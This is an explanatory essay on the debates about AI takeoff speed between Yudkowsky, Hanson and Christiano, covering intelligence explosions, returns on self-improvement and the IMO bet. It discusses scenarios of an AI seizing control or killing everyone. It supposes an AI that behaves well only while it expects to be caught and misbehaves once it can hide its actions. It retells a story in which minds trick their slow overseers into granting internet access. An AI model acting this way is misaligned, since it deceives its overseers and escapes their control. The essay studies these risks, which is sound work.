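# Yudkowsky and MIRI on why superhuman thinking, not the supply of AI labor, decides the outcome

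## The claim and its origin in the 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American AI theorist. In 2000 he co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He and MIRI hold that advanced AI will change the world chiefly by thinking better than any human. They think the supply of AI labor, meaning the work of AI systems of about human ability, matters much less. In their view, this labor might make the economy grow very fast, but it would not decide who controls the future. They therefore consider growth figures a poor guide to what is coming.

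An AI could outdo people in number, speed or quality of thinking, and the claim depends on distinguishing the three. A hospital that hires ten more doctors treats more patients, and if its doctors learn to read scans in half the time, the queue gets shorter. But if a patient has a disease that every doctor there would misdiagnose, hiring more of the same doctors or making them faster won't help, because the patient needs a doctor who can see what the others miss.

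In practice, numbers and speed can improve the quality of thinking somewhat, because a large team tries more ideas and a fast thinker checks more of them before the deadline. Yudkowsky often argues from speed, so a reader could accept much of his forecast without holding any particular view about quality.

### Good's argument and a definition of intelligence

The idea that better thinking could lead to still better thinking is older than MIRI. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, described it in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better machine than people can. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, so the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever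 make."

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes the passage and notes that many people have since questioned what Good called unquestionable. Good gave no reason to think that each improvement would be large enough to make the next one possible, and if the gains shrink quickly, the process will die down. Yudkowsky's report is about this problem. Yudkowsky also distinguishes Good's idea from a general economic speedup, which could happen without any mind smarter than a human.

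Calling one mind a better thinker than another requires some account of good thinking. In October 2008, Yudkowsky proposed that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization."

Yudkowsky uses "optimization" to mean steering the future into outcomes that a mind prefers and that chance would almost never produce. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints his example of a car. Randomly rearranging its parts would almost certainly not produce anything that moves, let alone a vehicle as good as the original. The less likely chance is to produce something as good, the more optimization the outcome took. Yudkowsky measures this in bits. An outcome embodies *n* bits of optimization if random sampling would produce something as good once in 2ⁿ tries, so 40 bits corresponds to about one in a trillion.

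"Cross-domain" excludes abilities limited to a single domain. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job, while a human can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess, while Kasparov could also act outside the game.

Efficiency here is the result divided by the resources used to produce it. Natural selection has power and breadth, since it produced both the bee and the beaver. But it needed enormous numbers of real trials over millions of years, so Yudkowsky rates it as very stupid.

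MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) starts from a similar definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," which covers steering and breadth but not the resources used. In a follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky lists it next to another by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defines intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time.

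Dividing by resources connects the definition to the claim about labor. A thousand more engineers of ordinary ability will have more total power to steer the world, but they also use a thousand engineers' worth of resources, so the group is no more intelligent by this measure. An engineer who works out on paper what the others would learn only by building forty prototypes scores higher. Nobody knows how to compute the score for a real mind, however, and this problem came up almost immediately when Yudkowsky tried the idea on an economist.

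### Hanson's economy of machine workers

The economist was Robin Hanson of George Mason University, who then shared the blog Overcoming Bias with Yudkowsky. Their main exchange took place in late 2008, and they debated again live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to Dai and Crowley's online guide *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which has the same title as the book.

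Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Hanson saw in the long record of growth a few eras of steady growth, each much faster than the last, which began with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He thought this pattern suggested that another jump was due within a century or so, after which the world economy would double every week to every month. His 1998 work, as Yudkowsky reports it, gave a doubling time of a month to a year. Both estimates are bold. An economy that doubles every month grows about four thousandfold in a year.

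The machine minds Hanson had in mind were emulations, scans of human brains running as software. In an ordinary economy investors can buy more machines but cannot buy more people, who take twenty years to raise. Emulations remove that limit, because anyone with a computer and a copy of the software has another skilled worker. Hanson told the story in steps:

- Once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups try it.
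- One of them succeeds, but its lead is unlikely to be much more than a year, since news of success draws in money and there are only so many ways to do the job.
- Competitors cut costs, with big savings at first and harder ones later, mostly through many small improvements.
- Firms start selling emulations when these cost less than the human wage in some profession. Regulators and customers may take months or years to adjust.
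- The new workers go on to improve computer chips and each other, and the whole economy speeds up. The leaders get very rich, but nobody takes over the world.

This is a world of AI labor, and growth statistics would describe it well. Hanson expected it because he thought useful tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community and leak from one firm to the next. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had planned to use computer tools to build better computer tools, which was about as close to self-improvement as a human team had come. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

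Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, thought Hanson's own scenario could end in a takeover. Whoever had the first cheap emulations could keep them in-house and copy a few loyal experts into millions of researchers with the same aims. Running at high speed, the copies would soon overtake every rival. Hanson answered that human projects leak, that copies would quarrel as twins do, and that wealth alone gives no edge in finding the next improvement. Whoever was right, Shulman's scenario is a problem for a strict reading of Yudkowsky's claim, because the emulations would win through number and speed, and none would have to be smarter than the person it came from.

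### Why Yudkowsky rejected the growth record

Yudkowsky thought Hanson's human growth figures were a poor guide to what would happen once AI took over engineering, because the trend depended on human engineers thinking at human speed. Over the whole period the figures cover, people developed farming, writing and science, but the brain that did the inventing stayed the same. An AI able to redesign itself would change the mind that does the inventing.

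Yudkowsky could believe in an economy that doubles every seven years if the next big innovation were a series of drugs, each worth five IQ points. If it were a self-improving AI, he saw no reason why the economy should be limited to doubling every month. It seemed absurd to him to predict the same doubling time in both cases without knowing which would happen.

Yudkowsky would not give a number of his own, because he thought his theory could support nothing more exact than "things should speed up here." Hanson replied that economists had tested their concepts on many cases over decades, while Yudkowsky had made his up himself, and that someone who can't connect his concepts to the historical record had better have other data. Hanson's complaint is fair. Yudkowsky may be right that the record stops being informative once the inventor changes, but that alone is not evidence about what comes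 next.

Near the end of the debate, Hanson guessed that for one AI to grow from unimportant to stronger than everyone else within about a week, its capability would have to rise by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings. Yudkowsky rejected this timeline. He expected that some years of work would bring an AI to a critical point, and that it would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, and further after that. He later added that his argument would hold equally well if the takeoff lasted two years instead of a week.

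Yudkowsky expected improvement to continue past the human level because, he said, human thinking has visible flaws, and one can get well beyond it just by correcting them. Hanson was not persuaded. He replied that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

The live rematch in 2011 revealed what may be the main disagreement, which is whether quality of thinking is a single thing that a project could get ahead in. Hanson compared intelligence to the "betterness" of New York City, which comes from thousands of small things and can't be found in any one place. Yudkowsky thought a mind was more like a car, a machine with a design and a function. If Hanson is right, a project would need to lead in thousands of separate skills and bodies of knowledge, which no small team could build up on its own, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, one good design could pull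 ahead in all of them.

### Chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence that design matters this much came from biology. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material, by the figure he used, and their lines split only a few million years ago. Natural selection did not speed up in that time. Yet chimpanzees take no part in inventing things and trading ideas, though the genetic similarity might suggest they would be about 95% as good at it as humans. Economists often point out that even the least productive party gains from trade, but Yudkowsky answered that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee takes more effort than anything it could offer in return would justify.

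Yudkowsky argued that a fairly small change to a brain can enormously increase what an animal can do, and that no number of chimpanzees could do the work of one engineer. He did not claim to know what the change was. He suggested that one improvement led to another, from modeling other minds to language to politics, or that thinking has a threshold below which a single missing part keeps the whole from working. He also admitted that he was arguing from a sample of one.

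Hanson explained the gap between humans and chimpanzees differently. He argued that when a useful change to the brain arose in early humans, chimpanzees could not get it, because genes do not cross between species. People can pick up each other's ideas through imitation and talk, which in his view is why no group of humans has ever left the others as far behind as humans left chimpanzees. In 2011 he went further and said that the key human advantage was culture, the accumulation of insights across many people and generations. Chimpanzees have a little culture, but he thought culture helps only above a certain amount, and that language and free hands took humans past it. This explanation does not require a big jump in individual brainpower.

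Anthropologists have made the same case in detail. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that humans may be smarter than other animals, but argue that no individual is nearly smart enough to work out alone everything people need to know to survive in so many habitats. People learn most of it from each other.

This weakens Yudkowsky's comparison but doesn't refute it. Part of what looks like better thinking is really a larger stock of shared knowledge, but something about human brains made rich language and culture possible. Chimpanzees with access to human books don't learn to read. So even on Hanson's account, a modest change in the brain allowed something that no number of the older brains could achieve.

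The AI researcher Paul Christiano raises a separate objection that seems harder to answer. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes him as saying that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for technology or science. It would therefore be unsurprising if some simple change would have made them much better at both. AI developers constantly push for useful abilities, so they should tend to find the simple changes as they go, and their progress should look smoother than the step from ape to human.

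### "That Alien Message"

Hanson's doubts about design went with his expectation that future minds would owe their power mostly to how much they knew and how much computing they could afford. If that knowledge comes from observation and experiment, a new mind has to wait for laboratory results like everyone else. Yudkowsky thought a well-designed mind would need far less data than people do, and he had already made that case in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008).

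The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star per second, and the pattern of bright and dim forms a message in binary. The message stops after about a month and a half and some four million bits. Scientists work out that the bits form a grid. Two theories survive years of scrutiny. One is that the grid is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other is that it shows a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change by fixed rules.

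Ten years later a second grid starts to arrive, and its first 128 bits already favor the five-dimensional picture. The third grid shows how the objects' motions are changing, and people have to make major revisions to their physics. The fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. By then humanity has worked out much of the physics of another universe from a handful of still frames.

Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. A superintelligence watching through a webcam, he claims, would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. (Three frames is the minimum for seeing acceleration: two positions give a speed, and a third shows the speed changing.)

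Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to how much can be learned from evidence, since each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability. But that limit is very high. A hundred bits with no redundancy could in principle single out one hypothesis among 2¹⁰⁰ (a 31-digit number) equally likely ones. He complains that when people hear there is a limit, they assume it must be near what humans manage.

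In the apple claim, Yudkowsky says that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, perhaps behind Newton's theory, but not that it would know which was true. It could hardly know, because near the Earth's surface the relativistic corrections to an apple's fall are about one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to detect. A better mind can think of the right theory early and see which measurement would decide between the two, but someone still has to make that measurement.

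The story's moral is about the quality of thinking, but the humans in it also benefit from speed and numbers. Nearly all of Earth's best minds work on each frame, and they have ten years to do it. At the end, the humans trick the senders, who are dim and extremely slow, into granting internet access, and then build their own technology in the senders' world. This takes three days by the senders' clock and half a billion years by the humans'. That advantage is mostly speed, though numbers also contribute a good deal. Yudkowsky asks the reader to treat a whole civilization thinking for a decade as a stand-in for one very good mind looking at one frame. That is reasonable for judging how much someone could learn from the data, but it leaves open how much computing a single mind would need to reach the same answer and whether anyone could build such a mind.

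## 2013: the argument about returns on better thinking

Whether anyone could build such a mind depends partly on how much thinking ability an AI would gain by working to improve itself, which Yudkowsky calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he tried to turn his disagreement with Hanson into a question about the size of these returns, and hoped economists would help answer it.

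### The Chicago reactor

Yudkowsky began with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above one and dies out if k is below one. If k is 0.5, for example, a thousand neutrons become 500, then 250.

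On December 2, 1942, Fermi's team slowly pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod until k reached 1.0006. The neutron level then doubled every two minutes. When the team shut the reactor down twenty-eight minutes later, the level had doubled fourteen times, to about 16,000 times its starting value.

The growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from fission products that broke down after the atom had split. The "prompt" neutrons, which came out at once, had a k of 0.9946, so the reaction would have died out with them alone. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. So the speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round takes as well as on k.

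For an AI, k stands for the return on a round of self-improvement. Yudkowsky meant this as an illustration and did not claim that minds behave like uranium. Fermi could calculate in advance when his reactor would start to run by itself, but nobody understands thinking well enough to calculate when an AI's self-improvement would sustain itself. Uranium bricks also don't push the control rod back out, whereas an AI that met an obstacle would look for a way around it.

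### Fizzle, combustion, explosion

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. If k is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle." Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance, so perhaps an AI's gains grow only as the logarithm of its effort. An AI that put a million units of work into improving itself would gain about 14 units of ability (the natural logarithm of a million). If it added those 14 units to its next effort, it would again end up with about 14. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then get little more done than one, so nobody would bother to make them.

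If k is slightly above one, the result is an "intelligence combustion." The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, as people invent things and use the proceeds to invent more. AI systems would join this process and gradually raise the growth rate, but no single AI would matter much compared with everyone else. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed that the account was fair.

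Yudkowsky expected k to be far above one, with very short rounds. He thought an AI would rewrite its own software and buy or steal time on existing computers, so it would not have to wait for new factories. By the time these easy improvements ran out, it would be smart enough to invent its own technology.

When Yudkowsky announced the report on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that if investment worked like a chain reaction, the investor with the highest returns should have taken over the Earth by now. Someone replied that humans might be an example. The discussion also covered the report's passage on China, which was growing faster than Australia because it could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. A high k therefore makes one AI dominant only if its discoveries don't quickly spread to its rivals.

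### Why he expected high returns

Historical growth curves vary widely. Chess programs need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in rating, which looks like diminishing returns. Intel's research spending also grew exponentially, but its chips improved even faster. Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to choose one of these curves and extend it to AI. He wanted a model of the underlying causes, including how hard the next improvement is to find and how capable the minds looking for it are.

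Yudkowsky's own case for a high k relied mostly on human evolution. It took roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million from there to modern humans. If each improvement to the brain were much harder than the last, the later stage should have taken far longer than the earlier one. He expected an AI to make the same kind of progress much faster because it could use its improved intelligence to design further improvements, which natural selection could not do.

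Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody knows whether the two intervals contain equal amounts of mental progress. Selection for intelligence may also have become much stronger as early humans began to compete using their brains, in which case more selection went into the later steps than the dates suggest. He replied that mutations with very small benefits usually disappear before they can spread, so the benefit of each improvement can't have fallen too far. This is decent evidence against a fizzle, but it comes from a single animal lineage and can't establish whether k for software is 1.1 or 10.

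### Many quick gains

An investment that returns 1.001-fold in an hour beats one that returns 100-fold in a year if the gains can be reinvested every hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so an AI that did this would end the year with 1.001⁸⁷⁶⁰, or about 6,300, times what it started with. For this reason Yudkowsky expected an AI to work on its own code first and leave slow investments such as chip factories until later.

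The calculation assumes that the AI finds another improvement every hour. If it ran out after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, its total gain would be only 2.7-fold, and the chip factory would have been the better choice. Yudkowsky accepted that the gains from changing the code would eventually reach a limit, but he thought the AI would by then be able to solve very hard scientific problems.

AI developers today work in much longer rounds. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that training a leading model can take three months or more. With four rounds a year, each new model would have to be about nine times as good as the last to match the hourly investment. Developers can also keep working on a model after its main training, which takes less time, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much this can improve the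 model.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) analyzes how growth depends on the length of each round of self-improvement, which he calls the generation time. In many models of self-improvement, capability rises to infinity by a fixed date. Yudkowsky gave an example of this, though he did not take it literally. If computer speeds double in eighteen months and the researchers run on those computers, the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that takes four and a half, and the total never exceeds thirty-six months. Ord proves that such a curve is possible only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough, which he considers highly unlikely. With rounds of fixed length, capability cannot reach infinity by a fixed date, but growth can still be faster than exponential, so Ord's result does not rule out a very fast takeoff.

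### Speed and serial depth

Yudkowsky ranked ways to improve a mind as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality." He thought Hanson's model of an economy of copied brains left out nearly everything interesting, because it only added workers. Hanson responded to a draft by saying that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean he thinks it is negligible, since every model leaves something out. Yudkowsky agreed in general, but thought this omission made Hanson's forecast predictably too low.

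He ranked speed above numbers because of serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another and so can't be shared among more workers. For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. Ten people can do things in ten years that a hundred people can't do in one. A fast processor can also imitate several slow ones by taking turns, but the reverse isn't always possible.

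A computer can run far more steps in a row than a brain can in the same time. A human neuron can fire about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred steps in a row, even if billions of neurons work side by side. An ordinary processor in 2013 could run about 10¹⁴ steps in a row in a day. A brain would need some 30,000 years to run that many, although each of the processor's steps is very simple.

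Serial depth is a good reason to prefer fast workers to many workers, but it doesn't show that the quality of thinking matters more than its speed. To support that claim, Yudkowsky pointed out that the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest neurons. He had once expected ever faster chips to drive an intelligence explosion, but by 2013 he thought that better algorithms would matter more than faster hardware, and that progress in AI had always been mostly about software.

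Evidence from the 2020s does not fully support this. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an estimate that better algorithms account for 46% of the recent growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and more computing power for the rest. Much of that computing power came from running more chips rather than from each chip getting faster. Still, hardware has contributed at least as much as software on this measure, and developers had to buy or build it.

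### Do numbers help?

Yudkowsky thought that science gains "ludicrously" little from extra scientists. The numbers of scientists and papers had grown enormously, but he doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He thought science would gain far more from an extra decade than from extra people.

Problems may get harder as scientists solve the easy ones, or discoveries may have to come in sequence. Yudkowsky called these the charitable explanations, and economists recognize both. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls them "fishing out" and "stepping on toes." It estimates that a century of technological progress in one decade would take about 600 times as much research effort. That is a very poor return, but in the paper's conservative scenario AI increases research effort ten-million-fold over the decade, which would be more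 than enough. So even if each extra researcher adds very little, enough of them could still produce a century of progress in a decade.

Yudkowsky preferred less charitable explanations. He suspected that scientific bureaucracy wastes talent, that old scientists block new ideas until they retire, and that large organizations allow only a few people to do important work, though he added that the sociology of science wasn't really his field. If he is right, this strengthens the case for AI labor. Copies of an AI need not compete for status or wait for an older generation to retire, and they may cooperate far better than people do. Yudkowsky made a similar point about a single AI spreading onto more hardware. So his evidence that adding more people achieves little doesn't show that the same would be true of adding more AIs.

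His most vivid example has the same weakness. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a team called The World. More than fifty thousand people took part at least once, about five thousand voted on a typical move, and five strong players advised them. Kasparov won after four months and sixty-two moves. Yudkowsky estimated that Kasparov had roughly 10¹⁴ synapses (the connections between neurons) and the team had a combined 10¹⁸.

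The team's size did help, since it played far better than its best members could have played alone. But most of the voters were weak players who contributed few good moves, despite adding many synapses. A team of AIs could have copied its best player five thousand times. Yudkowsky later noted that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's online forum during the game, while the team could not see his thoughts. He conceded that this weakened the evidence "substantially."

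### How much thinking humanity can use

An AI may not need as much computing power as all human brains together to compete with humanity. That total is about 10²⁶ operations per second, assuming seven billion people, each with 10¹¹ neurons, a thousand synapses per neuron and a hundred firings a second.

Yudkowsky argued that humanity can apply only a tiny part of its combined brainpower to any scientific problem. Most people are not scientists, and most scientists work on something else. Scientists also sleep, attend meetings and spend decades in school learning what others already know. They have to explain their ideas in words, because they cannot copy a thought into someone else's head. Even during a moment of insight, a brain is poorly suited to scientific work. Kasparov's brain performed far more operations per second than a desktop computer, but by 2013 a chess program on such a computer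 could beat him easily.

Yudkowsky concluded that a reasonably well-funded project might be able to buy as much computing power as humanity actually applies to such problems. He never multiplied the losses together, so this is a suspicion rather than an estimate. He also imagined Hanson asking why AIs would not have to spend most of their time earning a living, as people do. He answered that an AI well ahead of its rivals could earn money with a small part of its computing power. This assumes a lead that Hanson doubted the AI would have.

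Chan and colleagues have since made a similar rough calculation. OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text). In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of about twenty million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. The calculation assumes AI systems that are as good as human experts and cost no more to run than today's. If the estimate is roughly right, Yudkowsky was correct that one project could outthink the world's scientists, but it could do so with AI labor alone, before any of its systems surpassed the best humans.

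### Gains that come only once

If humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees by crossing a threshold for culture, as Hanson thought, most of their advantage may come from a one-time gain. The ability to handle abstract ideas may have been another such threshold. An AI that can talk and do algebra has already crossed both, and might gain much less from further improvements.

Yudkowsky set out this objection at length. He imagined a hundred million people who share none of what they learn. Getting them to share 1% of it might help them far more than going from 1% to 99%. In that case, a thousand minds with perfect communication might still lose to a hundred million people who share very little.

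Yudkowsky accepted that humans had probably crossed such thresholds, but he doubted that a young species had gone 99% of the way past them, or that none lay ahead. The printing press brought large gains long after people had learned to speak and write. All human societies have language, yet many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, which suggests that abstract thought comes in degrees. People also can't rewrite their own brains, expand onto new hardware or carry out billions of steps of reasoning without a mistake.

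This reply makes it hard to believe that humans are at the limit. It doesn't show that the remaining gains are as large as the one that separated humans from chimpanzees, and Yudkowsky admitted that growth records could hardly settle the question.

### Later estimates of the returns

Economists have since tried to measure something close to k. They call it the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort behind it doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research and quality means efficiency. If r is one, doubling the effort makes the software twice as efficient, so the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, and progress continues at the same rate. Progress speeds up if r is above one and slows down if it is below one.

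The scale differs from the reactor's, where any constant k above one gives steady exponential growth. Here, steady growth corresponds to an r of exactly one, so Hanson's combustion would lie near one. If r is above one, each doubling comes sooner than the last. In a logarithmic fizzle, r would fall toward zero.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In their own calculation, which uses the average of the underlying figures, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as it is now. This assumes full automation and no other obstacles. The uncertainty is large, since the plausible range extends below one in two of the three areas. The estimates could be too high because computing power grew rapidly over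 the same years and may explain some of the progress, or too low because most leave out improvements made after a model's main training.

Tadepalli's estimate is closer to one. He separates efficiency (how much research AI systems produce with a given amount of computing) from capability (the share of research tasks they can do). Efficiency has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. For capability he gets 3.45. An explosion requires both returns to be above one, because the research staff stops growing if AI systems can do every task but never become cheaper to run, and progress is limited by human researchers if the systems become very cheap but can't do certain tasks.

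Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. Earlier central estimates of r run from about 0.8 to 4. All are far above zero, which counts against the fizzle, but they don't show whether to expect Hanson's combustion or Yudkowsky's explosion. Chan and colleagues judge that automation has not yet sped up research enough to start an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

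Both works support Yudkowsky's doubt that more researchers can make up for less ability. In the standard economic model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and built his own model partly to avoid it. Chan and colleagues think even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case the usual estimates would understate how much smarter AI would speed up research.

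But in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency was the weaker of the two returns, so the supply of AI labor limited progress. This counts against Yudkowsky's view, though less than it seems to, because Tadepalli treats doing the same task better as a gain in efficiency. He also uses a fixed list of research tasks, which leaves out the possibility of a mind that thinks of tasks no human would have.

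Ord objects more generally that models in which progress means cheaper AI workers describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats their results as something of a lower bound, because an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But there is no agreed way to measure that intelligence, so economists still have no figure for the return that Yudkowsky cared about most.

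## 2021 and 2022: the case against economic growth as a measure, and "AGI Ruin"

Takeoff is the passage from AI of about human ability to AI far beyond it. There is no agreed way to measure an AI's intelligence, but statisticians measure economic output, and Paul Christiano used it to define a gradual takeoff. In his 2018 article *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the article over two days in September, in a text chat that MIRI published that November.

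### Christiano's test

World output grows by 3 to 4% a year, so it doubles around every twenty years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. Christiano's takeoff is therefore slow only compared with Yudkowsky's. The test also specifies the order of events but not their dates.

Christiano expected this order because weaker AI should already be very valuable. If a company could raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, he argued, then six months earlier someone should have been willing to spend half as much on an AI that could only transform it, because the profits in the meantime would be enormous. AI would therefore be a huge industry by the time it became dangerous. He imagined trillions of dollars of investment, and thought a small team was unlikely to find a big improvement that everyone else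 in such a crowded field had missed.

He made a similar argument about self-improvement. At some point AI will double the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three, but the process should start at roughly the pace of human research. If some AI could improve itself explosively in a day, an AI built years earlier could probably have done it in a month, so the earlier AI would have taken off instead.

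### Why Yudkowsky rejected output as a guide

Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year, with no year of 30% growth, until an AI killed everyone within seconds.

Much of his reasoning was about governments. He said researchers can already design a vaccine in a day but then spend years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. He also argued that rich countries could raise output enormously by allowing more housing and immigration, but choose not to. He saw no reason why governments that stop people from building houses would let AIs build them. He thought the company that ended the world might also be able to make a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

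Yudkowsky gave Bitcoin as an example of a technology that succeeded because it got around the regulators. A slightly better version of e-gold, an earlier digital currency, would have failed because e-gold was already illegal. He concluded that the economy rewards only cleverness great enough to bypass bureaucracy, and he thought an AI that clever would already be dangerous.

Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and power lines leave plenty of room for growth, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse. This seems right over a long enough period, since one permissive country could grow very fast. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only a delay, and if AI goes from useful to overwhelming in two years, a three-year approval process is enough to keep its effects out of the growth statistics.

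Yudkowsky also denied that nearly the same technology has nearly the same effect. No cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas came out a year earlier and reached a tenth of its transactions, and chimpanzees, though similar to humans, cannot get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Incentives can also make an AI's behavior change suddenly. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would behave well because it would expect to get caught, while one certain it could hide everything might misbehave. Its abilities would have improved only slightly, and no intermediate stage would have shown up in sales figures.

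Yudkowsky granted Christiano's point that AI developers aim for usefulness, which evolution did not select for in chimpanzees, and that AI progress might therefore follow a different curve. He still thought human evolution showed that a small change in design can bring a very wide range of abilities at once, and that developers might find such a change before their weaker systems had spread through the economy.

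Yudkowsky also thought the decisive system could come from outside the mainstream of the industry. Companies were spending billions on better software when a team of about fifteen people at the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Hardly anyone else was trying to build a system like it. Christiano thought AlphaGo had jumped ahead because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had previously set the standard. He thought such a jump would be much harder to repeat once many companies were spending heavily on the same thing.

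Yudkowsky did not rule out fast economic growth. He could imagine an AI persuading voters to accept open borders and new housing, which might double world output in four years, but he thought everyone would still die afterwards. Christiano could therefore be right about the doubling even if Yudkowsky was right about who ends up in control.

### The search for a bet

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted "crazy stuff at the end but no crazy stuff beforehand," which made it hard to test. They discussed Codex, OpenAI's newly released program for writing computer code. Christiano guessed that its value would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two.

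Growth was also hard to bet on. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve, but said his model did not rule it out. He added that growth clearly due to AI would look much more like Christiano's forecast than his own. Christiano later put a 25% chance on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, and offered to bet on it. He admitted the terms were unsatisfying, because Yudkowsky could hardly win until the world was about to end. Four years at 10% would also raise output by only 46%, well short of a doubling.

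They eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, with six problems over two days. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the terms of the bet, which was on whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal, under the contest's time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which by the definition he set in advance is usually the sixth.

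Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because the 92% probability he had given that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted rules on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to exist by July 15 and finish each day's problems within four and a half hours. Only complete solutions counted, and developers could not adjust the system after seeing the problems or pick the best of many separate attempts.

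That July, Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, announced that Google DeepMind's system had reached the gold standard. An experimental OpenAI model did too. Each solved the first five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Yudkowsky won the bet. According to a later comment under Christiano's post, he confirmed the result.

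Christiano had written that a win for Yudkowsky might raise his own probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he had said he would change his mind less if an AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. He had also warned that the bet would reveal little about investment in economically important fields, because automated theorem proving has a relatively low impact. He had added that it would not show whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in this one.

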